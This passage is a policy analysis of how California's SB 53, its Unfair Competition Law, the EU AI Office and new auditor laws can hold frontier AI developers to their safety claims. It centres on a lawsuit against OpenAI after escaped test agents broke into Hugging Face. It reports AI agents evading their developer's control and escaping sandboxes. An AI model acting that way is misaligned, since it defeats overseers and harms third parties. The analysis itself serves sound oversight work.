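The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, and the opening allegations do not mention SB 53. The $2,500 penalties also come from the Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts describe no separate SB 53 claim, so the state does not appear to be seeking that act's penalties of up to $1 million.

SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a breach of it can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state could argue that OpenAI made statements that SB 53 prohibits or failed to follow its published framework. The allegation that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies" could support that argument if those policies include the framework, but the complaint's introduction does not identify them. Nothing published about the case shows that the state has made this argument.

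Bonta has not publicly explained his choice, but the more general Unfair Competition Law suits these facts better because it avoids a dispute over whether SB 53 covers OpenAI's statements about monitoring and sandboxes. Under SB 53, he would have to connect those statements to catastrophic risk or to the framework. OpenAI could argue that a break-in without deaths or enormous damage had little to do with catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The state could reply that the definition includes models that evade their developer's control, and that a framework must address the risks of internal use.

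### What each law offers

Under the general law, a court can order a developer to change its testing or repay customers, as well as impose a fine. Such orders are the main remedies in the case against OpenAI. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but does not mention these orders. The Unfair Competition Law also applies to companies that train models below SB 53's computation threshold, and to harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged effects on its users, a kind of harm that SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not cover.

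The Unfair Competition Law can also apply to statements made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 does not penalise those statements, but a lawsuit under the older law can normally go back four years. Some of OpenAI's assurances about its testing may date from before 2026.

California's Unfair Competition Law may also cover smaller frontier developers, for whom SB 53 sets no penalties. If one of them misled the public about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could treat the statement as an unlawful business practice and seek up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 provides some support for this approach, since it does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", though a developer might object that the legislature meant to spare smaller companies.

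SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times the penalty for misleading consumers, which matters when a company has made one serious false statement that the state cannot easily divide into thousands of violations. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish claims that outsiders can check. A company can avoid liability for misleading consumers by saying nothing about safety, but a large developer must still publish a framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

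SB 53 also makes it easier to penalise a developer for breaking a promise. If a developer skips a test that its framework requires, the state does not have to show that the omission was likely to deceive consumers, most of whom have never read a framework. Under the general law, the state would have to prove that the practice was deceptive or unfair, or rely on SB 53 to show that it was unlawful.

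California's general consumer law is less exposed than SB 53 to a change in federal policy. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order does not repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53. A federal statute aimed at state AI rules might, depending on its wording, leave general consumer law in force. California could then still sue developers for misleading the public, but it could no longer make them publish the frameworks and assessments on which many such cases would depend.

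## How well the routes work in practice

California's consumer law and the European procedures rely on the same incentive. A developer that must put its safety claims in writing has a reason to keep them accurate, because an outsider might find a contradiction and take it to an authority that can demand the company's records. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports on models they use internally, because regulators can return to those written reports if a claim turns out to be inaccurate. It also accepts that a developer could understate the risks of an internal model if nobody outside the company can check.

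These routes work only if outsiders can learn enough to frame a challenge and the authority has staff who can judge it. The authority must also be willing to act, and must act before the disputed model causes harm or a newer one replaces it.

### What outsiders can learn

Some developers disclose far more than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular Stanford-led study, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. Its December 2025 edition covered 13 companies and gave them an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and some of the companies, so the fall does not prove that the same developers became more secretive. The scores also predate SB 53, which may have improved disclosure since. xAI's low score still matters because the company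 was one of only two publicly known frontier developers when the act took effect.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) automates this kind of scoring. Its software collects documentation from public sources and scores its completeness by consensus among several language models. The scores therefore reflect what an outsider can find, whereas the Stanford index of May 2024 used information supplied by the developers. The Atlas scores documentation partly against Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the documents required for high-risk AI systems, so a good score is weak evidence that a developer has met the separate duties for general-purpose models.

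A transparency report can also be complete but false. For example, a developer could report that outside evaluators spent 40 hours testing a model when they spent four. An outsider would need the evaluators' records to notice, and SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see them.

Even an accurate and detailed safety framework can be hard to use against the developer that wrote it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, notes that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI's published framework required.

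Frameworks also change, and an outsider can catch an unannounced change only by comparing the current text with a saved copy. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures such changes, and The Midas Project's public record helps others look for them.

The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour cannot establish what the laws require developers to show. A claim that a model cannot help make a virus covers every possible prompt, and testers can try only some of them. Such a claim is easier to refute than to prove, because a challenger needs only one repeatable failure. Outsiders lose this advantage when the claim concerns a company's monitoring or an unreleased model, because they have nothing to test.

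People concerned about some harms have no required statement to dispute. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) say SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and AI's potential to perpetuate racism and sexism.

### Staff and expertise

An outsider with good evidence still has to convince officials who may have little time to examine it. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI. Its evaluation unit, which would probably judge a disputed test, has only 36 staff, although the scientific panel and other outside experts can help.

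California's capacity is harder to measure because comparable staff and budget figures for its AI work are scarce. Cal OES mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no scientific panel to consult. The Attorney General's office has had to recruit an AI expert, so it is also still building its expertise.

Governments and AI companies recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose that one of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53 now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. One good recruit can make a large difference to a small state programme, but California will struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

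*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. If a company deletes the logs of a test run before anyone asks for them, even a skilled investigator may be unable to establish what the agents did. A company that expects a lawsuit normally has to preserve evidence, but it may not expect one until weeks after an incident.

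Authorities could rely more on independent evaluators, but evaluators need developers' cooperation. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports. An evaluator that publicly contradicts a developer may not get access to that developer's next model.

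### Political pressure

California's leaders currently have something to gain from confronting AI companies. In November, Governor Newsom presented in Washington a plan for stricter state rules, which he called a template for federal regulation. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes him as a likely presidential contender and says a series of technology outages had unsettled the public. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047 after the technology industry objected.

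An authority that responds to public alarm may overlook claims that have not caused any. The Attorney General sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but has published no finding on The Midas Project's February allegation. Publicity is only one possible reason for the difference, since the attack also had an identifiable victim and the allegation depended on a disputed reading of a framework.

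The federal government has tried to discourage state rules. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. Senator Wiener objected that Washington was refusing to regulate AI while telling the states not to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 has stayed in force, and California passed further AI laws in 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

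Any statute overriding SB 53 would have to pass a new Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats after the November elections. Wiblin campaigns for stronger AI rules, but he expects a strong AI bill to be difficult to pass even in this Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress, might attract enough support from both parties.

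The same majorities would make it hard for Trump's allies to abolish state AI laws without offering something in return. A compromise that replaced those laws with federal rules is more plausible, especially since CSIS finds that their core elements already serve as inspiration for a possible federal bill. Outsiders in California might then have to take their evidence to a federal agency, under whatever procedure Congress created.

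The US government has also pressed the EU to relax its digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped shape the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. Neither action targeted the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, but fining either company would test its independence from US pressure more.

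### Deadlines and new models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, at intervals of about 14, four and eight weeks. The legal time limits look short for public administration, but several may have to run one after another.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Incident report to Cal OES | 15 days after discovery |
| AI Office's decision on a complete qualified alert | 2 weeks |
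| Full model report, if the AI Office allows late filing | 15 business days after release |
| Provider's reply before an EU fine | at least 21 days |
| Summary of internal risks to Cal OES | normally every 3 months |
| Decision on a downstream provider's complaint | none |
| California Attorney General's decision on a complaint | none |

Suppose the full model report reaches the AI Office three weeks after release. The scientific panel then takes three weeks to approve an alert, the Office takes two to decide on it, and requests for documents and tests of the model take eight. The Commission could send the developer its preliminary findings 16 weeks after release and would have to wait three more weeks for the reply. Even on this optimistic schedule, OpenAI would have released a successor before the Commission could impose a fine, whichever of the three gaps applied.

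A dispute over a model's safety can still matter after a successor is released. The older model may stay on sale, and the developer may use it as the safe baseline for the next one. A penalty for a false statement also depends on what the company said at the time, not on whether customers still use the model. Slow proceedings can therefore still punish false statements and deter new ones, but they cannot prevent the first harm.

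The Commission can act faster through interim measures, and a California court can issue a temporary order. But both need evidence early, and much of the danger may arise before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing and ended within days, so no outsider could have challenged OpenAI's assurances about that test run in time to prevent the attack.

### The case for "trust but verify"

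The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. When SB 53 became law, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, praised it for requiring transparency that produces evidence. They called its approach lighter than SB 1047's because companies can fill in the requirements as they work out which practices are best.

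Both contributed to the Carnegie report of November 2026, which develops the argument. Ziosi and her co-authors write that lawmakers face a dilemma, because rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The companies design their own safeguards because they have much of the technical knowledge.

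The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California further strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. It also describes the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that will shape the state's approach for years. The choice matters to challengers because they can do little with a vague framework.

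The year's events support the authors' view that risks that once seemed hypothetical have become real. They offer less support for the "verify" half of the approach. SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model, and much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from the victim of an attack, independent researchers and an investigation under California's older consumer law.

### Critics who want stronger rules

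Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, identified this weakness before the act took effect. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they comply. It predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

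According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them in response to opposition. Audits would help most with claims that outsiders cannot test, such as whether staff watch a company's internal test runs.

Supporters of licensing would go further and require developers to get permission before release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* offers an argument for basing such decisions in law. In spring 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no fixed threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

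A licensing law could set the threshold in advance, require the authority to give reasons for its decision and let a court review it. Outsiders could submit evidence early enough to affect the release. But the authority would have to judge every application with the same shortage of experts that already limits the review of model reports. A developer could also present its licence as proof of safety, and an outsider would then have to argue against the government as well as the company.

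### Critics who want lighter rules

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 works because it requires disclosure and incident reports without imposing rigid technical rules or approval before release. In its view, this leaves developers room to experiment and lets the state base its rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks.

The principle that rules should follow experience now supports extending SB 53 somewhat, because authorities have to hear about incidents before rules can reflect them. Escaped agents broke into another company, so the risk has been demonstrated, but by the state's own reading SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

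Business groups have a better argument against mandatory audits. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that an early version of AB 1405 was premature because objective standards for AI audits did not exist, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. She warned that a register of auditors without such standards would encourage audits of inconsistent quality and create distrust. Two auditors could examine the same safeguards, use different tests and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. A favourable audit from the less demanding auditor would make a weak safety claim harder to challenge.

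Cost is another concern, particularly when several states require similar documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies could base public disclosures on the confidential summaries they already prepare for the authorities, with sensitive passages removed. It adds that researchers still need to study what its proposals would cost. Standard templates could save developers time and help outsiders compare companies' claims.

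### Independent auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create rules for AI auditors, although neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for recognition. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical experts and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

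The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result, so the company cannot offer a bonus for a favourable report. The pressure that Saurous described remains, because a developer can still choose a different organisation next time.

AB 1405 applies to a wider group. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out a covered AI audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The two laws define a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably be covered. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help make a virus might not need to register, because it examines the model, not the company's controls.

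Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, nobody may work on an audit of something they were responsible for at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the evidence should still exist if someone disputes a claim later.

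Outsiders will not automatically see what auditors and verification organisations find. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. A recognised verification organisation must also report to the agency and the legislature every year, but that report covers its methods, governance and funding, not its findings about particular models.

AB 1405 creates one new channel, through which any individual will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. A researcher who thinks an auditor approved a false safety claim could use this channel, but would have to show that the auditor broke the rules, not just that it reached the wrong conclusion. The law also forbids auditors to punish employees for certain whistleblowing. This gives some protection to evaluators'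 staff, whom SB 53 does not cover.

Audits may matter more in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A developer could use a favourable audit to show that it took care. But an injured person could use an unfavourable one to show that the developer ignored a warning, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to commission an audit.

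An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, according to the California Assembly, but the enacted law does not include one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards auditing requirements and that she expects 2027 to be the year of the AI audit.

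### California's next proposals

Within days of signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he also asked for recommendations on placing external safety evaluators at AI companies and having independent organisations verify the companies' frameworks.

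The resulting report of November 2026 proposes making voluntary audits compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the report's proposal that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Audits at release would miss test runs like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but this requirement would cover them.

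Several recommendations reported by CalMatters would help challengers directly. They would protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, require reports of more kinds of incident, and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under the recommendations, developers would also show that they can shut down their models in an emergency and disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development.

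The proposed power to halt a model would make early evidence more valuable. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. A researcher who could reliably make a model escape its controls might supply such evidence before anyone was hurt.

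From 7 December, lawmakers can introduce bills to carry out these proposals, which would require licensed auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings. If a researcher's results contradicted a developer's safety claim, regulators could compare those results with an independent assessment instead of relying on the developer's summary.
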